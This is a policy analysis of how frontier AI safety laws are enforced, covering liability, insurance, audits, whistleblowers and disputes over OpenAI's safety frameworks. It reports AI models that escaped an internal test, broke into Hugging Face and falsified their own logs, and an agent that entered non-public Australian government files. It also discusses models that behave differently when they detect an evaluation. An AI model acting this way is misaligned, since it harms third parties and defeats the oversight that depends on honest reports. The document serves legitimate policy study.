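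Shavell found that a negligence rule works better, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing. Without the test, this developer faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $6 billion, an expected cost of $6 million. With the test, it has no liability, provided that the courts would accept the test as proper care, so spending $5 million on it makes sense. If the developer had less than $5 billion in assets, though, it would skip the test under this rule too.

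These sums leave out the $80 million from launching first. Much of that money would come from the rival's customers, so it is not a loss to society if the company waits. But the company would lose it, and it is far more than either $3 million or $6 million. Liability for a rare disaster can therefore be a weak incentive even when the disaster would bankrupt the company.

There is good evidence of the judgment-proof problem in other industries. Trout cites empirical studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of it, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. Limited assets can also lead a company to spend more on precautions, since it might otherwise have had to pay that money to victims. That effect matters little when an accident is very unlikely, as the worst AI accidents probably are.

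A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. Shavell therefore considered making insurance compulsory. The company would then have to pay a premium based on the full harm, which discourages activities that aren't worth the risk. Whether compulsory insurance also encourages care depends on what the insurer can observe. Companies have a reason to finish their tests if the insurer lowers the premium for those that do. But if the insurer can't tell who has finished, full insurance removes the reason companies had to finish before they were insured.

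Shavell's other remedies also have drawbacks. A state could require every developer to own enough to pay for a catastrophe, but this would exclude small companies that could easily afford the *expected* harm from their models. It could make a parent company or controlling shareholder liable, which works if that party has money and enough control to insist on the test. Or it could regulate safety directly. He thought this would deal with carelessness directly, but only as well as the regulator can write the rules. It also doesn't make a company pay for the risk that remains after it follows the rules.

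### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed using punitive damages to make companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, while the companies are still solvent. Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation, and courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Under Weil's proposal, courts could also award them when an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could have done vastly more.

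Suppose the developer's untested model also has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a near miss, such as a brief loss of control that does $10 million of damage. A $50 billion catastrophe would leave $44 billion that the company couldn't pay. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected unpaid harm is $44 million. Near misses are 20 times as likely as catastrophes, so a court could recover the same expected amount by adding $2.2 billion of punitive damages to each near miss.

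If the test also halves the chance of a near miss, it now saves the company $3 million in expected liability for a catastrophe and $22.1 million for near misses. The total, $25.1 million, equals the expected harm the test prevents. In theory, the punitive damages have solved the judgment-proof problem before a disaster happens.

The award is hard to set because the court has to know the odds of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, damages of $2.2 billion would be ten times too high, and AI experts' estimates differ by at least a factor of ten. The award would also be 220 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so Weil's proposal may work only if courts treat catastrophic risks as a special case.

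Companies might also respond to liability by reducing near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A developer could train its model not to make the small, visible errors that lead to lawsuits without fixing the underlying fault. It could also save billions of dollars by concealing a near miss, the kind of incident regulators most need to hear about.

### When insurers make developers safer

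An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has its own reasons to prevent them. It can inspect the developer, charge it less if it is careful, leave it to bear part of each loss and refuse claims when it breaks the terms of the policy. But insurance also creates *moral hazard*, the temptation to be less careful because someone else will pay. Trout examines when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance business with an interest in the answer, though it did not fund the research.

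Trout argues that insurers can improve matters only if companies' incentives are poor to begin with. Accidents that hurt a company's own customers leave relatively little for an insurer to correct, because customers tend to abandon unsafe products. Insurers could help most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

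Trout then tested whether frontier developers are judgment-proof, using a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most insurance any company can buy commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because their investors might either put in more money or try to get out. These assessments rest on figures from mid-2025, when the start-ups' finances were already changing quickly.

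Trout was surprised to find that judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the damages it owes, was not the main problem. The race for market share looked at least as serious, because research on rare catastrophes attracts few customers in the short term. Rivals also get much of the benefit of safety research, since they can copy the results. A disaster at one company could ruin the whole industry's reputation, but the company taking the risk would bear only part of that harm. Young companies with ambitious founders may also be overconfident.

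An insurer that covered several developers would benefit from safety research at all of them. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash, which would have been very hard for millions of drivers to organise. Trout would like a single specialised insurer for AI catastrophes, ideally a *mutual*, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then lose money if another caused a disaster, so it would have a reason to want its rivals to finish their tests.

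Trout doesn't expect this to happen without legislation. Existing policies generally exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so hardly anyone is insured against an AI catastrophe. A law that required developers to insure against everything might make things worse by adding moral hazard for routine accidents that the market already handles. Trout prefers a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes and that developers can't meet through a *pure captive*, an insurance company that insures only its owner.

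For the developer with $6 billion in assets, $20 billion of cover would cost about $20 million without the test and $10 million with it, if the insurer charged only the expected loss. The $10 million discount is twice the cost of the test but far less than the $80 million from launching first, so the discount alone wouldn't make the company wait. The insurer could make it wait by refusing to cover an untested model, if the law also banned releases without insurance. The company then couldn't lawfully launch on Friday.

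That would give the insurer a regulator's power, and insurers haven't always used such power well. Critics whom Trout discusses have documented insurers that set prices too low to win business, failed to check on their clients, or encouraged box-ticking that protected clients from lawsuits without protecting anyone else from harm. A single insurer would not need to undercut competitors, but it would have few past AI disasters on which to base its prices. Insurance also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, as Trout accepts. Someone who uses a model to make a weapon is carrying out such an attack, even though a developer that skips a test is not.

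### Court orders, exclusion and personal liability

Some sanctions stop a company from doing what it wants, or penalize its decision-makers personally, instead of taking the company's money. They are especially relevant to a start-up that expects either to win everything or to go bankrupt, because fines have little effect on it.

An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it. An order to withdraw the model until the company finishes its test would reduce the gain itself. If the $80 million accrues evenly over the eleven days, each day is worth about $7.3 million, and an order that took effect at the end of the third day would limit the gain to about $22 million. A judge can hold anyone who defies an injunction in contempt of court, impose mounting fines and even jail the people responsible.

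A court order to halt a release that arrives after a month leaves the company with everything it has already gained, and no order can recall a model whose files anyone can download. California's penalty provision mentions only civil penalties. The act allows injunctions in whistleblower cases, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but those address retaliation against an employee. An attorney general who wanted to halt a release would probably have to rely on another law.

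Excluding a company from a market can cost it much more than a fine, and the cost grows with the company's size. If a company with a turnover of $20 billion made a fifth of its sales in one market, a 30-day exclusion would cost it about $330 million in sales. If it counted all of those sales as a loss, the threat would deter it from skipping the test once the probability of exclusion rose above 24%. The start-up in the race might lose its lead if it were shut out of a large market for a month, and it values that lead far more than cash. But exclusion also harms customers, including any hospitals that have come to depend on the model.

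Two of the frontier laws contain something like this power. The Illinois registration rule bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The penalty is $1,000 a day, so a company could ignore the ban for a year for $365,000. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of turnover. In both cases, a company that disobeys faces only a financial penalty unless a court or another authority can block the model itself.

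Personal liability can deter executives with a smaller fine than the company would need to face, because they weigh the fine against their own share of the gain. If the chief executive owns 1% of the company, her share of an $80 million gain is $800,000. With a one in ten chance of having to pay, a personal fine of $8 million would make her expected penalty equal to her gain, whereas the company's fine would have to be $800 million. This advantage disappears if the company is allowed to reimburse her, and it is smaller for a founder who owns a large part of the business.

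A prison sentence is harder to pass on to others than a fine. Shavell thought the fear of prison might influence people who would be careless if only their assets were at stake, but he added that criminal punishment is expensive for society. Becker likewise noted that prisons need guards and buildings, whereas a fine costs the public almost nothing to impose. The penalty provisions of the California and Illinois acts apply to the developer and not to its executives.

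It also matters who in a firm is penalized. Pommey (2026) shows that when the people in a firm may be unable to pay a penalty in full, it can be best to impose all of it on the person who hires others to take precautions. Economists have often assumed that the division of a penalty makes no difference, because the people in the firm will adjust their contracts to account for it, but that doesn't hold when they may be unable to pay. For a frontier developer, Pommey's result is an argument for holding the chief executive responsible instead of the engineer who ran the test. Making the engineer liable might do little except lead good engineers to work elsewhere.

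Executives who face prison may become too cautious, or avoid asking for reports that might contain unwelcome findings. An executive who breaks a rule out of conviction may accept the risk of prison as well as a fine.

### Evidence from other industries

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that tried to measure how far legal threats change what companies do, covering violations from pollution and unsafe workplaces to price-fixing. The review searched 41 databases and other sources, and combined results from laboratory experiments, surveys asking managers how they would act in imagined situations, and official records.

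The table gives their average results for cross-sectional studies, which compare different companies rather than following the same ones over time. A positive number means less offending. The group comparisons give the difference between two sets of companies in standard deviations, a measure of how widely companies vary. The correlations run from −1 to 1, so the two kinds of number aren't directly comparable.

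| What the authorities did | Measure | Results combined | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed or changed laws | Group comparison | 5 | 0.021 | Narrowly not |
| Punished offenders | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | No |
| Punished offenders | Group comparison | 5 | 0.204 | No |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | No |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Group comparison | 8 | 0.871 | Yes |
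| Several of these together | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | Yes |

Punishment did not reliably reduce corporate offending in these studies. The group comparisons are so imprecise that the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.10 and 1.50, from a large increase in offending to a large decrease. The few studies that followed companies over time found no significant effect of punishment or regulatory policy either.

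The results for regulatory policy conflict, with a large benefit on one measure and none on the other. The effect is hard to measure in cross-sectional studies because regulators tend to inspect companies they already suspect. If those companies offend more often, inspections can look useless or even harmful even when they work. Simpson and colleagues also found that weaker study designs tended to show stronger deterrence, which is a reason to be careful with the encouraging results.

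CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime policies, used the 2014 review to classify corporate deterrence as ["Ineffective"]. That rating seems too strong. For regulatory policy, CrimeSolutions relied on the 18 correlations and left out the eight group comparisons that found a large benefit. It also left out combinations of measures, which had a small but significant effect on companies and individuals.

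A later analysis by much of the same team, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), also supports combining measures. Across 80 results from 58 studies, only the use of several measures together consistently deterred offending. The team recommends regular inspections with some cooperation or education, alongside other interventions. The criminologist John Braithwaite (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016) praised the team's diligence but noted the limits of the studies available for most of its tests.

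None of this shows that a large enough fine would fail. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders usually run little risk of being caught, and that fines are often smaller than the harm done. Becker's model predicts weak deterrence under those conditions. The evidence is therefore stronger against California's $1 million cap than against the EU's cap of 3% of turnover, which exposes the largest developers to far larger fines than most companies in these studies would have faced. It also suggests that a regulator with a fixed budget should hesitate to spend it all on prosecutions if it could also pay for inspections.

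## Detecting a breach

Prosecutors and inspectors cannot act on a breach that nobody outside the company knows about. Suppose the company stops its two-week test on the third day and launches on Friday. The engineers running the test, the head of safety and whoever approved the launch all know. For the company to be penalised, one of them has to leave a record or talk, the information has to reach an official, the official has to recognise it as a breach, and the state has to prove it. If each step has a 70% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of a penalty is 24%. Making any one step certain would raise it to 34%.

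### Visible and hidden breaches

Anyone can see some breaches, such as a company launching a new model without publishing a transparency report on its website. Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered. But a missing report or registration is a breach only if the law covers the company. Coverage depends partly on how much computing power was used to train a model, which often only the developer knows. When state officials recommend changes to the thresholds, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) directs them to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

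A skipped test is much harder to spot. A company could describe three days of work in its transparency report so that it sounds like two weeks, and outsiders would be no more likely to notice this than the skipped test. A bad test can be even harder to detect, because the company may have spent the full two weeks asking the model the wrong questions. Unsafe internal use may leave no public trace, since a company owes no transparency report for a model it hasn't released.

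Investigators depend on the records a company has kept. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years anything they redact from their published documents, but it imposes no general duty to keep test logs or minutes of launch meetings.

Officials can learn about a hidden breach in five main ways.

| Channel | What sets it off | What reaches officials |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | An event that meets the statute's definition | A short statement from the developer |
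| Summary of internal risks | The developer's own assessment | A confidential summary, about every three months |
| Whistleblower | An employee's decision to speak | Whatever the employee knows and can show |
| Subpoena or information request | An official's suspicion | The records the developer has kept |
| Audit (Illinois, from 2028) | The calendar | A report with the developer's redactions |

Only the audit regularly puts an outsider in front of the developer's records.

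### What developers report about themselves

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
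- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Ending a test early isn't on the list of incidents to report. The company would have to file a report only if a listed incident happened later, and an official would then have to ask how the model got through testing. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only developers' reports.

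The summaries of internal risks could alert officials before anything goes wrong. They cover "any assessment" the company makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models, but the act gives the office no express power to demand the full assessment. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and a public summary could help attackers, but it also prevents knowledgeable outsiders from reading the summaries and pointing out errors. Without another source of information, the office will struggle to tell whether a summary is accurate or flatters the company.

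### How two intrusions came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced it had detected an intrusion. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that Hugging Face also stopped the activity on its own systems, and that OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* instead reports that about a week passed before OpenAI and independent researchers identified the intrusion, but a regulator did not find it in either version.

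SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack either, at least in the state's view. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The first three categories are easy to rule out because the hack did not kill or injure anyone, and nobody has suggested that it did anything like $1 billion of damage.

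The fourth category comes closer, because an independent report found that the models had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving their developer. But they did so during an evaluation of their hacking skills, so the exception for evaluations may apply. A lawyer could reply that it shouldn't, because a hacking test isn't designed to make models deceive the company running it. The state would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of a catastrophe.

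This narrowness was partly deliberate. One amendment listed by the California Assembly committee limited certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Narrow reporting has a benefit, because an office that received hundreds of trivial reports might overlook a serious one. But models that escape a test and break into another company are hardly trivial, and officials would learn more from reports of such near misses than by waiting for someone to get hurt.

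Illinois set a shorter deadline than California but copied its four categories of incident, so the shorter deadline doesn't apply to incidents outside them. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, Engadget reported. That describes the Hugging Face intrusion well, but the monitoring would inform only the developer unless the law also required the developer to report what it found.

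Most of what the public knows about the intrusion comes from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. The AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregularities in May. According to Mission Local, the two organisations agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An official would need that information to determine whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework. Officials can use a subpoena to demand it without the company's agreement. California's attorney general has since served a subpoena, but it took a public scandal to prompt it.

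The other intrusion took longer to emerge. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending in Australia, and the agent got into non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which sets out documents that a minister tabled in Parliament. The last date is from KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

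| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | September 10 | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | September 11 | 84 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and closes the portal | September 15 | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | September 19 | 92 |
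| The prime minister tells the public | September 24 | 97 |

About two-thirds of the time between the breach and OpenAI's email may have passed before the company discovered the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. A reporting deadline can't shorten that part of the delay, because it is counted from the day the company discovers the incident. If OpenAI discovered this one on August 12 and California's 15-day limit had applied, it would have had to report by August 27, two weeks before it sent the email.

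That report would have gone to California, though, not to Australia. SB 53 allows state officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It doesn't require anyone to tell the organisation whose systems a model has entered.

OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that OpenAI's own disclosure policy puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". Delaying public disclosure can be sensible when publicity would help criminals exploit a flaw that the victim hasn't fixed, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

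The Australian government lost time as well. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the agency first rated the incident as low impact. KBIA reported that an inquiry would examine why the country's security agencies hadn't noticed the intrusion. They learned of it only because OpenAI searched its old records, which a less diligent developer might never have done, and then told them. According to CBS News, OpenAI's review also found unexpected activity on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau, so the Australian case was not the only one that had escaped notice.

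### Employees who speak up

Until Illinois audits begin, the engineers who saw the test stop on day three may be a state's best chance of finding out. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the developer has broken the act. It also protects her if she reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule.

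If a company fires an employee and she shows that her disclosure contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and provide monthly updates on its response. They must share these disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter, except those whom a disclosure accuses.

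Whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported criticism that late amendments narrowed protection to these roles, excluding freelancers, temporary workers and most staff. A salesperson who receives an email about the abandoned test isn't covered, nor is an outside contractor who helped run it.

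The salesperson has more protection than that criticism suggests. An older California law protects employees in any job who report violations of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves it. Abandoning a test that the framework requires is such a violation. She has less protection if she believes the model is dangerous but can't identify a rule the company has broken, because SB 53 protects that kind of warning only when it comes from a covered employee. The contractor may have no protection in either case, even though developers might hire outsiders to evaluate models.

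Illinois adopted California's whistleblower protections, while New York's act has none, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Even a well-protected engineer may stay quiet, because few companies build frontier models and she may worry about finding another job in the field. She also can't report a breach she doesn't know about. If her manager tells her that another team finished a required test, she may never learn that it didn't.

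### Auditors whom the developer hires

An auditor can look for breaches without waiting for an employee to come forward. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mandates audits and gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. California and New York have no equivalent mandate, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, although six companies have voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors.

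An auditor who compared the company's framework with its test logs should discover that a test meant to last two weeks lasted three days. But the audit happens once a year, so the model might have been on sale for months by then. The audit mandate covers the act's section on frameworks and transparency, but not its section on reporting incidents. An auditor could still check whether the company followed its own plan for responding to incidents, because the framework must include one.

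The auditor's report must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials also receive the redacted copy, and DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles them to the full one. The developer initially decides what it needs to remove to protect trade secrets or security, so the state may have difficulty telling whether a redaction serves those purposes or hides an embarrassing finding.

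It isn't obvious who will audit AI developers. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, observe that AI auditors have no licence, registry or disciplinary board. Accounting firms know how to check a company against its stated controls but have to acquire the technical expertise. Specialist laboratories understand the models, but many have research relationships with the developers they would audit, and the act forbids financial ties. The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company, so they stand to gain if the profession develops, but the shortage they describe is plausible. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028.

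### What happened when Gujarat stopped polluters choosing their auditors

The Illinois act forbids developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the results, but lets them choose and pay the auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies lose that choice. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had hired private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their measurements to the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

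Under the old system, plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. On paper, the regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

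For the plants in the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements, and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

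At the plants that stayed in the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below it, where they were less likely to attract attention. In the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's audits across the two. This suggests that the firms already knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it honestly.

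About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or having its electricity cut off, for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They expect the changes to depend on one another. For instance, higher pay alone might achieve little if a plant could still bribe the auditor and nobody repeated the measurements.

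Illinois has not adopted any of the four changes. Its auditors will still know that a developer can replace them the following year. The state could create a central fund fairly easily, since it already plans to divide the cost of administering the act among large developers. Random assignment would be harder because there are only a handful of developers and few qualified auditors.

Repeat measurements might work even better for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a stored copy of a model stays the same, so a second team could rerun some of the developer's tests on the exact version that was released. The developer would have to keep that copy and give the team access to it, which would make a surprise inspection difficult.

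Other differences make the Gujarat results a less reliable guide to Illinois. Gujarat's auditors compared measurements with numerical limits, whereas an Illinois auditor must judge whether a developer has "substantially complied" with requirements that include following a document the developer wrote. Honest audits also mattered in Gujarat because the regulator could shut a plant down. In Illinois, an honest audit can lead to a fine of a few million dollars, which might not persuade a developer to change anything.

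### Passing the test while breaking the rule

Accurate measurements can still mislead an honest auditor if they are taken at the wrong time. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming, so they could have run their pollution controls especially well on those days. Volkswagen used software to do something similar with its diesel cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of programming the cars to detect official emissions tests and turn their pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

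Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed official laboratory tests for years. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to some of the cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found higher emissions than in the laboratory. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year and confessed only after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models.

A frontier developer could cheat in a similar way by giving evaluators a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells. A model might also behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models can often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. Investigators could eventually find the code that Volkswagen's engineers wrote to cheat, but a model can learn to behave differently under test during training, and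 engineers can't yet reliably detect this by inspecting its weights.

Outsiders can test a model that is already on sale by using it as customers do and comparing its behaviour with the developer's published results. They can't do this with a model a company keeps for internal use, and both of the 2026 intrusions began in internal testing. For models on the European market, the AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information. The Commission could use these powers to check whether the model a company tested is the one its customers are using.

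## Wording, exemptions and approval before release

Even if an inspector proves that the company stopped its test on the third day, the company can still deny a breach. It can say that its framework never required the other eleven days, that an exemption covers its case, or that it changed the framework on Wednesday. Whether such a defence works depends on who chose the wording. The defence matters less if the company needs permission to launch.

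### Rules that developers write for themselves

Developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and they could drop a commitment whenever they liked. For example, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

SB 53 makes these voluntary promises harder to abandon. A large developer must always have a framework that covers ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and manages the risks of using its models internally. The statute's fines and whistleblower protections apply even to promises that no law would otherwise have required.

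California left the content to the companies because, as Ziosi explains, lawmakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. The disclosures are supposed to provide evidence for better laws later.

A developer can still change its promise. Suppose it shortens its required test from two weeks to three days. Under the statute's text, as AGORA reproduces it, the developer has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The act is also unclear about whether a change takes effect when the developer adopts it or only when the developer publishes it. If adoption is enough, the published policy could still describe a two-week test up to 30 days after the developer abandoned it. The transparency report due at launch could describe the three-day test without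 mentioning the earlier two-week requirement.

A framework can include rules that make it harder to amend. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the legal department oversees changes, and material ones go to a board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its framework, so skipping those steps would arguably breach that law too. But the framework doesn't explicitly require either body to approve the changes.

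The company could also have written a vague promise, which is difficult to break. The attorney general can check whether a developer tested for two weeks much more easily than whether it tested for "an appropriate period". OpenAI says in its governance framework that it "may" consult outside experts and that it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Some developers' frameworks also let them relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without one. The threat of a fine thus gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove the details that made its framework informative. California could resist this by treating a very vague framework as failing to meet the statute's requirements. According to Ziosi, one of the choices the state faces as it puts the law into practice is how detailed a framework must be.

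### The dispute over OpenAI's frameworks

The first public test of these duties concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's older safety document. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating also required OpenAI to have safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group believed OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

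OpenAI answered that its critics had misunderstood the requirement. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, states that OpenAI had "recently realized" the requirement's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

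Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The system card partly supports the critics. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, but it also took the model's hacking results to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that US government testers had seen the model make progress over tens of hours. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy. It also acknowledged that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate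 for a full report on internal safeguards. OpenAI would therefore struggle to show that it had the safeguards if the framework did require them, so a great deal depends on how the framework is worded.

A court would have to decide whether the framework means what OpenAI intended or what a reader would have understood. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, but nobody knows whether a California court would treat a safety framework that way. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, but that rule doesn't directly address how to interpret a company's framework. If an ambiguous promise always means what its author later says it meant, the duty to keep it barely constrains the author. Yet a fine for an honest drafting mistake would encourage every developer to write more vaguely. The good-faith exception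 would not prevent such a fine, because it covers only a company's statements.

In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

By September the dispute was about the newer framework. OpenAI had designated its May document as its framework under SB 53, while keeping the Preparedness Framework alongside it. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had then released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them the risk tiers that the May document describes. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports finding no mention of the tiers in the models' system cards.

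OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. It said the May document explains how its practices match particular legal requirements.

How strong the allegation is depends on the type of risk:

| Risk | What the May framework contains | Strength of the allegation |
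|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three tiers; the second closely matches the Preparedness Framework's "High" | Weak in substance, because readers can roughly translate one rating into the other |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three tiers | Depends on whether the older ratings are an adequate substitute |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers, and an approach that OpenAI calls "exploratory" | Weak, because OpenAI had no tier to assign |
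| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | Strongest |

The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. It does cover AI that improves itself, but that is only one way of losing control. OpenAI states in the May framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to summarise the assessment in its transparency report. Otherwise, it will have to rely on the phrase "where appropriate and practicable", which would be an awkward defence because its own models had escaped from a test that summer.

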